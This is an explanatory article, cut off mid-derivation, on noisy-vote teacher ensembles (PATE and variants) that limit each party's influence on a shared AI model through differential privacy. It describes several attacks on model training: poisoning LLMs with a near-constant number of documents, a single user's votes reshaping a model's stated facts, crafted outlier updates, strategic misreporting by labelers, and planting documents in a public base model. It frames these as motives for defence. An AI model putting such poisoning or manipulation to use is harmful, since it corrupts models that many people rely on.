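# Noisy-Vote Ensembles: Limiting Each Party's Influence on a Shared AI Model

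## The problem of one party's influence, and the basic terms

In a noisy-vote ensemble, several AI models, each trained on a different contributor's data, vote on the answer to a question. The system adds a random number to each answer's vote count and announces the answer with the highest total. Computer scientists developed the design to protect the privacy of the people whose data is used. It also limits how much any one contributor can influence the result, which makes it a candidate for AI systems that many people with conflicting views have to share.

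A party (or "stakeholder") is any person, group or organisation whose data or preferences feed the shared system, such as a hospital with patient records or a citizen who rates an assistant's answers. Much of the work on conflicting preferences concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's responses, and the developer fits a "reward model" that predicts those judgements, then trains the AI system to produce responses with high predicted reward. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that fitting one reward model to people who disagree already aggregates their preferences, though in an opaque and possibly flawed way.

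A judge can exploit averaging by misreporting a rating. For example, three people rate a response from 0 to 10, and the developer averages their ratings. Two of them honestly give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person reports 3, the average is 5. If they report 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the rating they wanted.

It is less clear whether people do this to real AI systems at any scale, but there is decent evidence that they behave differently when they know an AI will learn from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a small sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, describes five experiments with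 roughly 200 to 300 people each, in which players who believed they were training an AI held out for fair splits more often, even when this meant earning less. The researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool allows that the players may have followed their natural dislike of unfair offers. The experiments are therefore evidence against assuming that training data records ordinary behaviour, but they provide little evidence about selfish manipulation.

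A trained model can also reveal parts of its training data, and a hospital or firm that worries about this may withhold or falsify its data.

A further problem is that annotators' answers may not reflect real preferences, and no rule for combining answers, including a cap on each party's influence, can fix this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no settled preference and make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

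### Why pooled training sets no fixed limit

In ordinary training, the developer pools all the parties' data and fits one model to it. The usual reassurance is that one party among thousands should hardly affect the model.

In distributed training, many computers each calculate a proposed change to the model, called an update, and a central server commonly pools the updates by averaging them. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single participant who knows what the others have sent can make the average equal any value. Suppose 99 participants each propose a change of +1 to some number inside the model, and the last one wants the average to be −5. That participant sends −599, because (99 − 599)/100 = −5. The same method works for any weighted sum in which every participant has some weight. In this example, the server could prevent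 the attack by rejecting values outside the range from −1 to +1, since one participant could then shift the average by at most 0.02 per round.

The lemma doesn't settle the matter for parties that contribute documents or ratings, because they have much less freedom than a party that sends raw updates. The experimental evidence is fairly discouraging, though. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included some malicious documents. Whether the documents changed the model depended on their number and hardly at all on their share of the data. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest and were no harder to change. The changes were narrow, later training on clean data weakened them somewhat, and the models were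 small by 2026 standards. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in experiments on small open models that one ordinary user's up and down votes could lastingly change what a shared model presents as fact.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study parties who want a better outcome for themselves rather than sabotage. In one of their examples, two labelers judge two possible responses that differ on two features, which we can call brevity and sourcing. Response A scores ½ on both, while response B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on sourcing. The first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about sourcing, so honest reports give A a total value of 1 and B a total of ¾, and the system picks A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike sourcing as strongly as they like brevity, A's reported value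 falls to 0 for the first labeler and stays at ½ for the second. B's total is still ¾, so the system picks B. The lie raises the first labeler's true value from ½ to ¾ and cuts the second's from ½ to 0.

With more labelers and a longer list of features, the damage can grow. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for one published RLHF method, a single strategic labeler, however many others there are, can in the worst case make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something nobody cares about. The proof uses a simplified model in which each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) suggests that the problem is sometimes milder. If labelers are perfectly decisive, so that a liar can change only which response they pick and not how reliably they pick it, RLHF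 converges to a rule under which labelers gain nothing by lying. The severity of the problem therefore depends on the kind of feedback the developer collects. But a developer who runs ordinary pooled training cannot guarantee in advance a limit on how far any one party can move the result.

### Separate models, one vote each, noise on the count

Instead of pooling the data, the developer can divide it into non-overlapping parts called shards, ideally one per party, and train a separate model on each. Each model, called a teacher, casts one vote per question. A party's data, however extreme, affects only that party's teacher, and so only one vote. The developer then adds random noise to the count before announcing the winner (a noisy vote), which obscures the effect of any one vote. The general method, called subsample-and-aggregate, dates from 2007. It computes an answer on each shard and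 combines the answers by a rule whose result no single shard can change much. Its best-known form in machine learning is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), from 2016.

Usually the developer keeps the teachers private. The teachers vote on a batch of questions, and the developer trains a new model, the student, on the noisy results alone and releases only the student. The teachers and the student may all start from a public model, meaning one whose training data the guarantee doesn't cover. Some versions add abstention, which means the system gives no answer when no option has enough votes. The ensemble loses some accuracy or quality because each teacher sees only a slice of the data and the noise sometimes makes the wrong answer win. The capability cost is this loss compared with a single model trained on all the data without noise.

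For example, a developer might train one teacher model on each of 100 parties' data, then ask all the teachers whether an assistant should give its opinion on a contested political issue when a user asks for it. If 60 teachers vote yes and 40 vote no, the vote margin, which is the difference in votes between the winning answer and the runner-up, is 20. If one party replaced its entire dataset, only its own teacher's vote could change, so the count would stay the same or become 59 to 41 or 61 to 39.

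### Influence and differential privacy

A party's influence is how much the probability of any outcome can change when that party changes what it contributes. Suppose seven friends choose a restaurant by show of hands and split four to three. Any one of the four could reverse the result by switching, which would change the winning restaurant's probability from 1 to 0, the largest change possible. If the vote were seven to zero, no single switch would change the result. In a plain count, a voter's influence therefore depends on how close the vote is.

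The idea of limiting one party's influence is older than its use in computing. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, trace it through economics papers on auctions and large markets, which relied on the observation that a participant with almost no effect on the outcome has little to gain by lying. They interpret differential privacy as a strict version of this idea, because it bounds every contributor's influence whatever the other contributors do.

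Formally, let *M* be a randomised procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two collections of data that differ only in one contribution. *M* is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

When δ is zero and ε = 0.1, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so an outcome with a 10% chance without a party's data has a chance between about 9% and 11% with it. Raising ε to 1 raises the upper end to about 27%. At ε = 5 the factor is 148, and the chance could go from 10% to more than 99%, which is hardly a limit. The other parameter, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that break the rule. It needs to be very small, because a procedure that had a one-in-a-million chance of publishing a party's whole file, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition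 with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001.

In an old survey trick, a researcher who wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes asks each respondent to toss a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has cheated says yes with probability ¾, and someone who hasn't says yes with probability ¼. No answer proves whether the person cheated, but the researcher can still get a good estimate from the total number of yes answers. The ratio of ¾ to ¼ is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

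The definition doesn't specify what counts as one contribution. If it is a single patient's record, the guarantee protects that patient, but a hospital with 10,000 records could still have a lot of influence. A party-level guarantee covers everything one party contributes, and any claim about limiting a party's influence needs one.

Privacy loss also accumulates across questions, which is called composition. Under the simplest rule, the ε values add up, so 100 questions at ε = 0.1 each give a total ε of 10, or a factor of about 22,000. More careful accounting methods give smaller totals. One of them, data-dependent accounting, assigns less privacy loss to questions on which the votes agreed, because changing one vote would probably have made no difference.

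### Strategyproof and approximately truthful rules

A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the rating example, the developer could make the rule strategyproof by using the median (the middle value) instead of the average. The median of 6, 6 and 3 is 6, and it stays 6 if the dissenter changes the 3 to a 0. Conitzer and colleagues note that the median is strategyproof provided that each rater only wants the final rating to be as close as possible to their own.

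Majority voting on a single question with two options is also strategyproof, because no voter helps their own side by voting against it. With three or more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, implies that every reasonable voting rule will sometimes reward a dishonest vote. This matters for an assistant, which chooses among an enormous number of possible responses. Using the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategyproof RLHF method must either follow one fixed labeler or always choose between the same two options. They also show that with *k* labelers, the method's total benefit to them can be as low as 1/*k* of the best achievable. Avoiding these limits requires extra assumptions about the problem.

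A weaker property is therefore of interest. A rule is approximately truthful if misreporting can gain a party at most a stated small amount. Say a town sets its library's weekly opening hours by averaging 1,000 residents' answers on a scale from 0 to 40. A resident who wants longer hours gains by writing 40, but one answer can move the average by at most 40/1,000 of an hour, or 2.4 minutes, so few people would bother to lie. Formal versions limit the expected gain, averaged over the rule's own randomness, and so treat parties as risk-neutral. *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, makes this assumption explicit.

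In the library example, privacy and truthfulness both depend on how much one person's report can change the published result. If a different report would hardly change the result, the result reveals little about that report, and the person has little to gain by lying. McSherry and Talwar observed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that differential privacy limits the incentive to lie for this reason. According to *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2018), for ε up to 1 and outcomes valued on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε-differentially private rule is approximately truthful, with a maximum gain of 2ε from lying.

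Limiting each party's influence has a drawback, which Pai and Roth credit to Nissim and colleagues. If no report changes the outcome much, a party does nearly as well with a false or careless report as with a true one. A party that cares about secrecy might therefore lie, because it loses almost nothing by lying. Nissim and colleagues also construct a pricing example in which misreporting is slightly better for a party than telling the truth, and the lies leave the organiser of the scheme worse off.

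## How separately trained models are combined by noisy voting

### Subsample-and-aggregate

Noisy voting grew out of a method for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's record. A health agency, for example, can hide each patient's record by adding noise as large as the biggest change that any single record could cause in the published figure, but for many statistics that much noise makes the figure too inaccurate to use. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011; the full version of a 2007 paper) gives the example of k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups and reports the centre of each group. In some datasets, moving one point can shift the centres across much of the data's range, so the noise needed to hide the shift makes the reported centres useless. When the groups are clearly separate, though,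 moving one point hardly changes the centres, and a random sample of the points has roughly the same centres as the whole dataset.

Subsample-and-aggregate makes use of this. In its simplest form, the agency follows four steps:

1. Divide the records at random into equal parts.
2. Compute the statistic separately on each part.
3. Combine the answers with a rule that a few odd answers can't move far, such as the median.
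4. Add random noise to the combined answer and publish only the result.

For example, nine parts of a hospital database might give estimates of 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 9.0 days for the average stay. The median is 5.1. Each record sits in one part, so replacing a record can change only one estimate. If the replacement turned the 4.8 into 1,000, the median would still be 5.1, but the average of the estimates would jump from about 5.5 to 116. The limit of one changed estimate holds for any program that takes in records and returns a number, so the agency doesn't have to analyse how the program works.

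The argument assumes that the parts don't overlap, but in the original paper they can. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith simplify their analysis by drawing each part as a fresh random sample, so a record lands in one part on average but can land in several. They prove that when the number of parts *m* is large, a record almost never lands in more than √*m* of them, and they add enough noise to cover that many changed answers. Later accounts, such as Ji, Lipton and Elkan's *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (2014), describe a true partition, in which one record affects one answer. A system that promises each party a single vote needs a true partition.

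The right amount of noise depends on how closely the answers agree. In the hospital example, changing one estimate can move the median by at most 0.1. If four parts had answered 2 and five had answered 8, changing one estimate could move the median from 8 to 2. The agency would like to add little noise in the first case and a lot in the second, but the amount of noise itself reveals something about the data. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith solve this with a quantity called smooth sensitivity. It accounts for how unstable the median would become if two, three or more records changed, giving less weight to cases that need more changes. The noise level then varies only gradually between similar datasets, so it reveals little about the data.

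A median needs answers that lie on a line. For answers made of several numbers, such as a set of cluster centres, the same authors use a rule called the centre of attention. The agency draws a ball around each answer, just big enough to contain slightly more than half of all the answers, and picks the answer with the smallest ball. An outlier can't be picked because its ball would have to be very large. Replacing one answer can't move the pick far either. The balls around the old and new picks each contain more than half of the unchanged answers, so they overlap, and the distance between the picks is at most the sum of the two radii.

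The method needs a lot of data because every part must be large enough to give a usable answer on its own. Many standard settings need at least about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) parts, ignoring constant factors, according to *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* (Brown, Linder and colleagues, 2026). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, that is about 14 parts, and so about 14 times the data needed for one estimate without privacy. With ε = 0.1, it is about 138 times. Brown and colleagues have a method that cuts the data needed by a chosen factor *t*, but its running time grows exponentially with *t*, and it works only for statistics that never fall when more data arrives. It also evaluates the statistic on many overlapping samples, which would take a great deal of computation if each evaluation meant training a large model.

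### Teachers, votes and a student

A trained model is also something computed from data, so a developer could train one model per part and try to combine the models. Combining their internal numbers directly is unpromising, because two neural networks can behave identically while their internal numbers differ completely. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, combined the models' answers instead. Their method, PATE, works as follows:

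1. Split the private data into *n* parts that don't overlap, and train one teacher on each part.
2. Take a question *x* from a public collection, and have every teacher choose one of the possible answers.
3. For each answer *j*, count the teachers that chose it. Call this count $n_j(x)$.
4. Add a separate random number to each count and record the answer with the highest total:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_j \left\{ n_j(x) + \mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) \right\}$$

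5. Repeat for a fixed number of questions, train the student on the recorded answers, and release only the student.

Here "arg max" means the answer with the largest total, and Lap(1/γ) is a random number from the Laplace distribution. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is 1/γ, which is called the scale of the noise. A smaller γ therefore means more noise and more privacy. (Papernot and colleagues write at one point that a large γ gives strong privacy, but their own theorem implies the reverse.)

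They also give a formula for how often the noise overturns the vote. With two possible answers and a vote margin of Δ, the losing answer wins with probability

$$\frac{2 + \gamma\Delta}{4\,e^{\gamma\Delta}}.$$

Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers and noise with a scale of 20 (γ = 0.05). With the same noise, the 60–40 "yes" vote on whether an assistant should give political opinions would come out as "no" about 27.6% of the time. If one teacher switched to "no", making the vote 59–41, that would rise to about 29.5%, so one party can change the probability by about two percentage points.

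The benefit of the noise is clearest in close votes. If 101 teachers split 51 to 50 in favor of "yes", one teacher switching to "no" reverses the result of a plain count. With the noise, the same switch lowers the chance of "yes" from about 51% to about 49%.

But this noise would be far too strong for a small group. It would overturn a unanimous vote of ten parties 38% of the time, compared with about 1% for a hundred parties. A developer with only ten parties would have to use much less noise, which would give each party more influence. Splitting a fixed dataset among more teachers increases the margins, but this helps only up to a point because each teacher learns from less data and eventually becomes inaccurate.

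The noise is also hard to generate correctly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a standard program for drawing Laplace noise can produce some values and never others. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) describes a known flaw of this kind that can break the privacy guarantee after a few questions. To keep the guarantee in practice, a developer needs a sampling program that avoids this flaw.

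Papernot and colleagues give two reasons for training a student instead of letting the teachers answer users' questions directly. First, privacy loss accumulates with every answer, so the teachers would need more and more noise to serve more users, and eventually their answers would be useless. Second, the guarantee covers only the noisy answers. The developer trains the teachers without protection, so anyone who got hold of a teacher might be able to extract its training data. The student learns only from public questions and noisy answers, so once it has its labels, people can ask it any number of questions, or inspect its internal numbers, without further privacy loss.

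Every label weakens the privacy guarantee, so the student should learn from as few as possible. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, the student had 9,000 public images, and the teachers labelled only 100 of them. The student learned from the rest using a generative adversarial network. A second network produced fake images, and the student learned to put the fakes in a separate class and every real image in one of the ten digit classes. This taught the student what digits look like in general, so it needed the 100 labels mostly to learn which digit was which.

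### Gaussian noise and questions left unanswered

The original design worked poorly when there were many possible answers. Each answer gets its own random number, so with 150 answers, any of the 149 losing answers could receive a large one. Laplace noise produces very large values fairly often. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and produces very large values much less often. Its scale is the standard deviation σ.

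With two possible answers and a vote margin four times the noise scale, the paper's formula gives Gaussian noise a 0.2% chance of overturning the result, compared with 2.7% for Laplace noise. At eight times the scale, the chances are less than one in 100 million and about one in 1,200. The paper's illustration gives about one in ten million for Gaussian noise at four times the scale, which doesn't match its formula. Two kinds of noise with the same scale don't give the same privacy, so these figures exaggerate or understate the Gaussian advantage depending on the setting. But in a test with 1,000 teachers, the Gaussian version consistently had lower privacy loss at equal accuracy.

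Their next change was to let the system give no answer. A split vote costs more privacy to answer, and its winning answer is also more likely to be wrong. Their "confident aggregator" therefore checks for a strong majority first:

1. Take the vote count of the leading answer and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁.
2. If the total is below a threshold *T*, give no answer, and leave the question out of the student's training.
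3. Otherwise, add fresh Gaussian noise with a smaller standard deviation σ₂ to every count, and return the answer with the highest total.

The check needs noise too. Without it, one party could decide whether the system answered when the leading answer had exactly *T* votes, and anyone who saw an answer would know that at least *T* teachers agreed.

Papernot, Song and colleagues look for thresholds between 60% and 80% of the number of teachers. In one run on images of 150 different printed symbols, they used 5,000 teachers, a threshold of 3,500 and σ₁ = 1,500. With these settings, a unanimous vote passes the check about 84% of the time, and a leading answer with only 2,000 votes still passes about 16% of the time. On two datasets, they used 250 teachers and a threshold of 300, which is well outside the range they recommend. Even a unanimous vote could then pass only when the noise raised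 its count above the threshold, which happened about 40% of the time.

Abstention loses more useful information when the votes are about preferences. If teachers disagree about which digit an image shows, some of them are wrong, and dropping the image loses little. If parties disagree about whether an assistant should discuss a political issue, the developer needs to know about that disagreement, but the threshold tends to remove such questions from the student's training. Users will still ask the released student about them, and its answers will depend on its public data and what it learned from less contested questions.

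The third change, the "interactive aggregator", avoids wasting privacy on questions the student can already answer. The student first gives a probability for each answer. The system multiplies these by the number of teachers to get expected vote counts, then subtracts them from the real counts. For example, if 90 of 100 teachers choose answer A and the student gave A a probability of 20%, the difference is 90 − 20 = 70. The system adds noise to the largest difference and, if the total passes the threshold, runs the usual noisy vote. If the student had given A a probability of 95%, there would be almost no difference, and the system would use the student's answer as the label. If the difference is small and the student is unsure, the question gets no label.

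The student's predictions need no protection, because the student has learned only from noisy answers. The system compares those predictions with the teachers' answers before reinforcing them, which should catch mistakes the student is confident about. A new student has no useful predictions, so Papernot, Song and colleagues began with the confident aggregator, which gave the student about 3,400 labels from 6,000 questions. They then put 10,000 more questions through the interactive aggregator.

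### Which data goes to which teacher

Both PATE papers define their guarantee for a change to one training example. Whether it also covers a change to all of one party's data depends on how the developer divides the data among the models.

If the developer distributes all the records randomly among 250 teachers, a hospital with 10,000 records has about 40 with each teacher and could affect all 250 votes. If the developer gives all the hospital's records to one teacher, the hospital can change only one vote.

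Papernot and colleagues note that PATE doesn't restrict how the data is divided, so it can be sharded by party, and that each teacher can use a different training method. They suggest using PATE where privacy rules or competition already keep datasets apart. Teachers trained on random shards tend to agree because the shards are similar, and the resulting large vote margins survive a lot of noise. Teachers trained on different parties' data may agree less, because those datasets differ in size and content. A teacher trained on a small clinic's data may be inaccurate, and teachers trained on the preferences of groups that disagree will vote differently however much data they have.

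A developer can put several small parties into one shard to give their teacher enough data. Each of these parties can still change at most one vote, but they share that vote, and the largest party may dominate it. A person can also appear in more than one shard, for example as a patient of two hospitals. That person can affect two votes, so a guarantee that assumes one vote per person overstates their protection.

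### Unequal votes

In ordinary PATE, every teacher's vote counts equally and everyone gets the same privacy guarantee. If some people want stricter privacy than others, the developer has to stop collecting labels when the strictest limit is reached. *Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2022) offers two ways to avoid this.

In "upsampling", the developer copies the data of less concerned people to several teachers. The shards then overlap, and someone whose data goes to three teachers can change three votes. The authors list this method as unsuitable for data spread over different parties, because the developer has to be able to copy records between shards.

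In "weighting", the shards stay separate, and the developer groups people with the same privacy limit under the same teachers. Teachers whose data has a looser limit get heavier votes. A person can change a vote count by at most their teacher's weight. For example, suppose 50 parties accept ε = 1 and 50 accept ε = 3, and the developer sets weights that are proportional to these limits and add up to 100. Each vote from the first group then counts for 0.5, and each vote from the second counts for 1.5.

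Upsampling and weighting both produce many more labels than ordinary PATE from the same data. In a test on handwritten digits, 34% of the data had a limit of ε = 1, 43% had a limit of 2, and 23% had a limit of 3. Ordinary PATE produced about 365 labels before it had to stop, compared with 1,333 for upsampling and 1,312 for weighting, and the labels were about equally accurate. Mühl and colleagues also tried leaving some teachers out of some votes, but this generally worked poorly, probably because fewer teachers voted.

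People who ask for less privacy have more effect on the result. This does no harm for images of digits, but it is hard to defend for decisions about how a shared assistant should behave, because a group with good reason to fear exposure, such as patients with a stigmatised illness, would probably ask for more privacy and so have less say. A developer could use the same technique with weights based on something else, such as the number of people each party represents. An organisation with a weight of 10 could then move the count by 10 votes, so the developer would have to state the limit on influence separately for each party.

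Mühl and colleagues also think individuals should choose a privacy level such as "high" or "low", after a clear explanation of the risks, rather than a value of ε, which is very hard to interpret. A regulator or ethics committee would then set the value of ε for each level, and should make even the loosest level strict enough to give real protection. If these limits also determined voting weights, the regulator or committee would in effect be deciding how much influence each group has, perhaps without intending to.

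### Who sees the raw votes

In the basic version of PATE, the developer holds all the data, trains the teachers and sees the exact vote counts, so the noise protects the parties from people who use or inspect the student, but not from the developer. The parties also have to trust the developer to add the noise.

Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *CaPC Learning*, designed a version called Confidential and Private Collaborative (CaPC) learning for parties that don't want to hand over their data. Each party keeps its own data and model, and the parties label examples for one another. According to *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (2022), the voting parties, called "answering parties", communicate through cryptographic methods that keep the examples and the models' internal numbers confidential. The released labels still carry noise, as in PATE, because encryption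 hides the individual votes but the result itself can still leak information.

Secret sharing, a standard cryptographic technique, makes it possible to count votes without seeing them. To vote "yes", a party picks a random number, say 7,342, and sends it to one server, then sends −7,341 to another. Each server sees only a number that looks random. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the parties, and the sum of the two totals is the number of "yes" votes. If each server adds noise to its own total before they combine them, neither learns the exact count. Real systems, including CaPC, need more elaborate methods, for instance to find the winning answer without revealing the counts.

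Choquette-Choo and colleagues contrast CaPC with federated learning, a form of distributed training in which the raw data stays with the parties. In federated learning, the updates the parties share can still reveal private information, and everyone has to agree on the model's structure in advance. CaPC improves each party's own model and produces no central model. Parties that wanted one shared assistant would therefore have to add a step in which a single student model learns from the noisy votes.

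Hiding the votes makes cheating harder to detect. A party that runs its own teacher can vote however it likes, with or without a trained model, whereas a party whose teacher is trained by the developer can influence its vote only through its data. Either way, the party has only one vote, provided the system checks that each vote is valid. In the secret-sharing example, a party could send numbers that add up to 1,000 instead of 1, and neither server would notice. This is the same attack as the −599 update in the averaging example, so a system with hidden votes also needs a way to prove that each vote is worth exactly one.

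### What the noise and the vote count don't limit

The limit on influence covers only what a party contributes to its own shard. It does not cover several other components of the system that also affect the student's behaviour.

If all 100 teachers start from the same public language model, and each party has only a few hundred ratings to train its teacher with, every teacher will probably repeat the public model's answer on a question the ratings don't cover. The vote will then be close to unanimous, and the noise won't change the result. This would look like strong agreement among the parties, although none of them has expressed a view on the question. Data-dependent accounting would also assign very little privacy loss to such a question, so the records of the process would look excellent. Someone who had planted documents in the public model's training data would have influenced all 100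 votes at once. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this might take only a small number of documents, though the effects they produced were narrow.

The developer also chooses the questions and the possible answers. A developer who asked the teachers whether an assistant should "refuse" or "comply" would not learn that most parties wanted it to comply with a warning. The choice of questions matters more when there are few. In the digit experiment with 100 labels for 9,000 images, the student's behaviour on the other 8,900 came from the public images and the training method. This is harmless for digits because the developer can test the student against the right answers. With preferences, two students that agree on all 100 labelled questions could behave very differently on others, and the developer could not use the votes to choose between them. PATE also requires public examples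 that resemble the real task, which may not exist for some parties' concerns.

The guarantee is also strongest for a single party acting alone. If ten parties coordinate, they can change ten votes, which is enough to turn a 55–45 result into a 45–55 one. A party that can register under ten names can do the same alone. Stronger noise reduces a bloc's effect but makes the result less accurate for everyone. It also doesn't determine who counts as a party, which the developer or whoever governs the system has to decide before the first vote.

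## What is proved about privacy

If the developer adds Laplace noise of scale 1/γ to every vote count and announces only the winner, the announcement is differentially private with ε = 2γ and δ = 0. Papernot and colleagues used γ = 0.05. They describe this setting as ε = 0.05 per question, but their theorem gives ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, replacing one party's entire dataset can multiply or divide the probability of any answer by at most about 1.105. The theorem holds for any number of parties and answers, and for any split of the votes.

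### Why one noisy vote is private

When a party's teacher switches its vote, one answer loses a vote, another gains one, and the other counts stay the same. The probability density of Laplace noise at *x* is proportional to $e^{-\gamma|x|}$, so changing a count by one vote changes the density of any noisy total by a factor of at most $e^{\gamma}$. Two counts change, so the density of the whole list of noisy counts changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\gamma}$, which makes the list 2γ-private. The winner is computed from this list alone, so it can't reveal more about the data than the list does and is also 2γ-private.

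This short proof fails if parties can approve as many answers as they like. One party could then move all *m* counts by one, and the same reasoning would give only *m*γ. *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) shows that this kind of bound is far too pessimistic when the developer announces only the winner. The better argument goes as follows:

1. Pick an answer *j* and hold the noise on all the other answers fixed.
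2. Answer *j* then wins if its own noise, $L_j$, is at least some threshold *r*.
3. Now change one party's data. At worst, *j* loses a vote and its strongest rival gains one, so *j* still wins if its noise is at least *r* + 2.
4. Laplace noise exceeds *r* + 2 at least $e^{-2\gamma}$ times as often as it exceeds *r*.

In symbols, with *D* and *D′* as the data before and after the change,

$$\Pr[M(D')=j] \;\ge\; \Pr[L_j \ge r+2] \;\ge\; e^{-2\gamma}\,\Pr[L_j \ge r] \;=\; e^{-2\gamma}\,\Pr[M(D)=j].$$

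This holds for every fixed value of the other noise, so it also holds on average. Swapping *D* and *D′* gives the limit in the other direction. *N-grams Bayesian Differential Privacy* (2021) uses the same step for scores that can rise or fall. With 20 options and γ = 0.05, announcing the winner of an approval vote gives ε = 0.1, while publishing all 20 noisy counts could give ε = 1.

The privacy loss is only γ if a party joins or leaves instead of switching its vote, because then no count rises while another falls. *Free Gap Estimates from the Exponential Mechanism, Sparse Vector, Noisy Max* (2020) proves this halving for a broader family of methods. Authors use different comparisons, so two papers can report ε values that differ by a factor of two for the same system. The relevant figure is 2γ when the goal is to limit the influence of a party that might alter its data.

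Proofs of this kind are easy to get wrong. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) reports that earlier versions of the algorithm also released the winner's noisy score, until researchers found subtle errors in the privacy proof. That problem concerns general scores. When each party casts a single vote, the short proof above covers all the noisy counts. The 2024 formalization gives a computer-checked proof for announcing the winner alone. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) ran the algorithm many times and looked for statistical evidence against its claimed ε. The tests rejected values slightly below the claimed one and accepted values above it, so the theorem overstates the privacy loss very little.

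### How often the noise overturns a vote

The previous section gave a formula for the chance that the losing answer wins a two-way vote. It comes from the difference between two Laplace variables. If "yes" leads "no" by Δ votes, "no" wins when its noise exceeds the noise on "yes" by more than Δ. Measured in units of the noise scale, the lead is *t* = γΔ. The probability density of a difference *x* ≥ 0 between two such noise values is

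$$\frac14\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-|u|}\,e^{-|u-x|}\,du \;=\; \frac{(1+x)\,e^{-x}}{4}.$$

Where *u* lies between 0 and *x*, the two exponents add up to −*x*, which contributes $x\,e^{-x}$ to the integral. The regions on either side contribute $\tfrac12 e^{-x}$ each. Adding up the density over all differences greater than *t* gives the chance of an upset:

$$\int_t^{\infty} \frac{(1+x)\,e^{-x}}{4}\,dx \;=\; \frac{2+t}{4\,e^{t}}.$$

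With 100 parties split 60 to 40 and γ = 0.05, *t* is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the chance is 3/(4*e*), the 27.6% given earlier. The table shows what happens when one majority party switches and when there are ten times as many parties.

| Vote | Margin | *t* | Chance that the minority answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 20 | 1 | 27.6% |
| 59–41 | 18 | 0.9 | 29.5% |
| 600–400 | 200 | 10 | 0.0136% |
| 599–401 | 198 | 9.9 | 0.0149% |

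The noise level and the privacy guarantee are the same in all four rows. A 60% majority is unreliable among 100 parties but almost certain to win among 1,000, so a developer who can recruit more parties gets more accurate answers without weakening the privacy guarantee.

In the 600–400 vote, one party switching its vote changes the chance of an upset by about one thousandth of a percentage point. But the ratio between the chances before and after the switch is about 1.096, close to the maximum of 1.105. Differential privacy limits this ratio, so by that measure the vote is nearly a worst case, even though the party has almost no chance of affecting the outcome.

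With more than two answers, Papernot and colleagues add up the formula's result for each losing answer. The total is an upper limit because it counts a case more than once when the noise lifts several losing answers above the leader.

### Gaussian noise and Rényi privacy

Later versions of PATE use Gaussian noise, which needs a different measure of privacy loss. Moving a Laplace distribution by one vote changes the probability of any value by at most a fixed factor, but for a Gaussian distribution the factor grows without limit toward the tails. Values that far out are extremely rare, so a sensible measure should give them little weight.

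Rényi differential privacy does this by averaging the ratio of probabilities instead of taking its maximum. For an order λ greater than 1, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim M(D)}\!\left[\left(\frac{\Pr[M(D)=x]}{\Pr[M(D')=x]}\right)^{\lambda-1}\right].$$

The average is over outcomes *x* drawn from *M*(*D*). A higher order gives more weight to large ratios, and as λ approaches infinity the loss becomes the ordinary ε with δ = 0.

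The calculation for Gaussian noise is short. Bun and Steinke (2019), in *Average-Case Averages*, give the loss between two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ as $\lambda d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where *d* is the distance between their centres. A switched vote moves two counts by one each, so $d^2 = 1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, and the loss is

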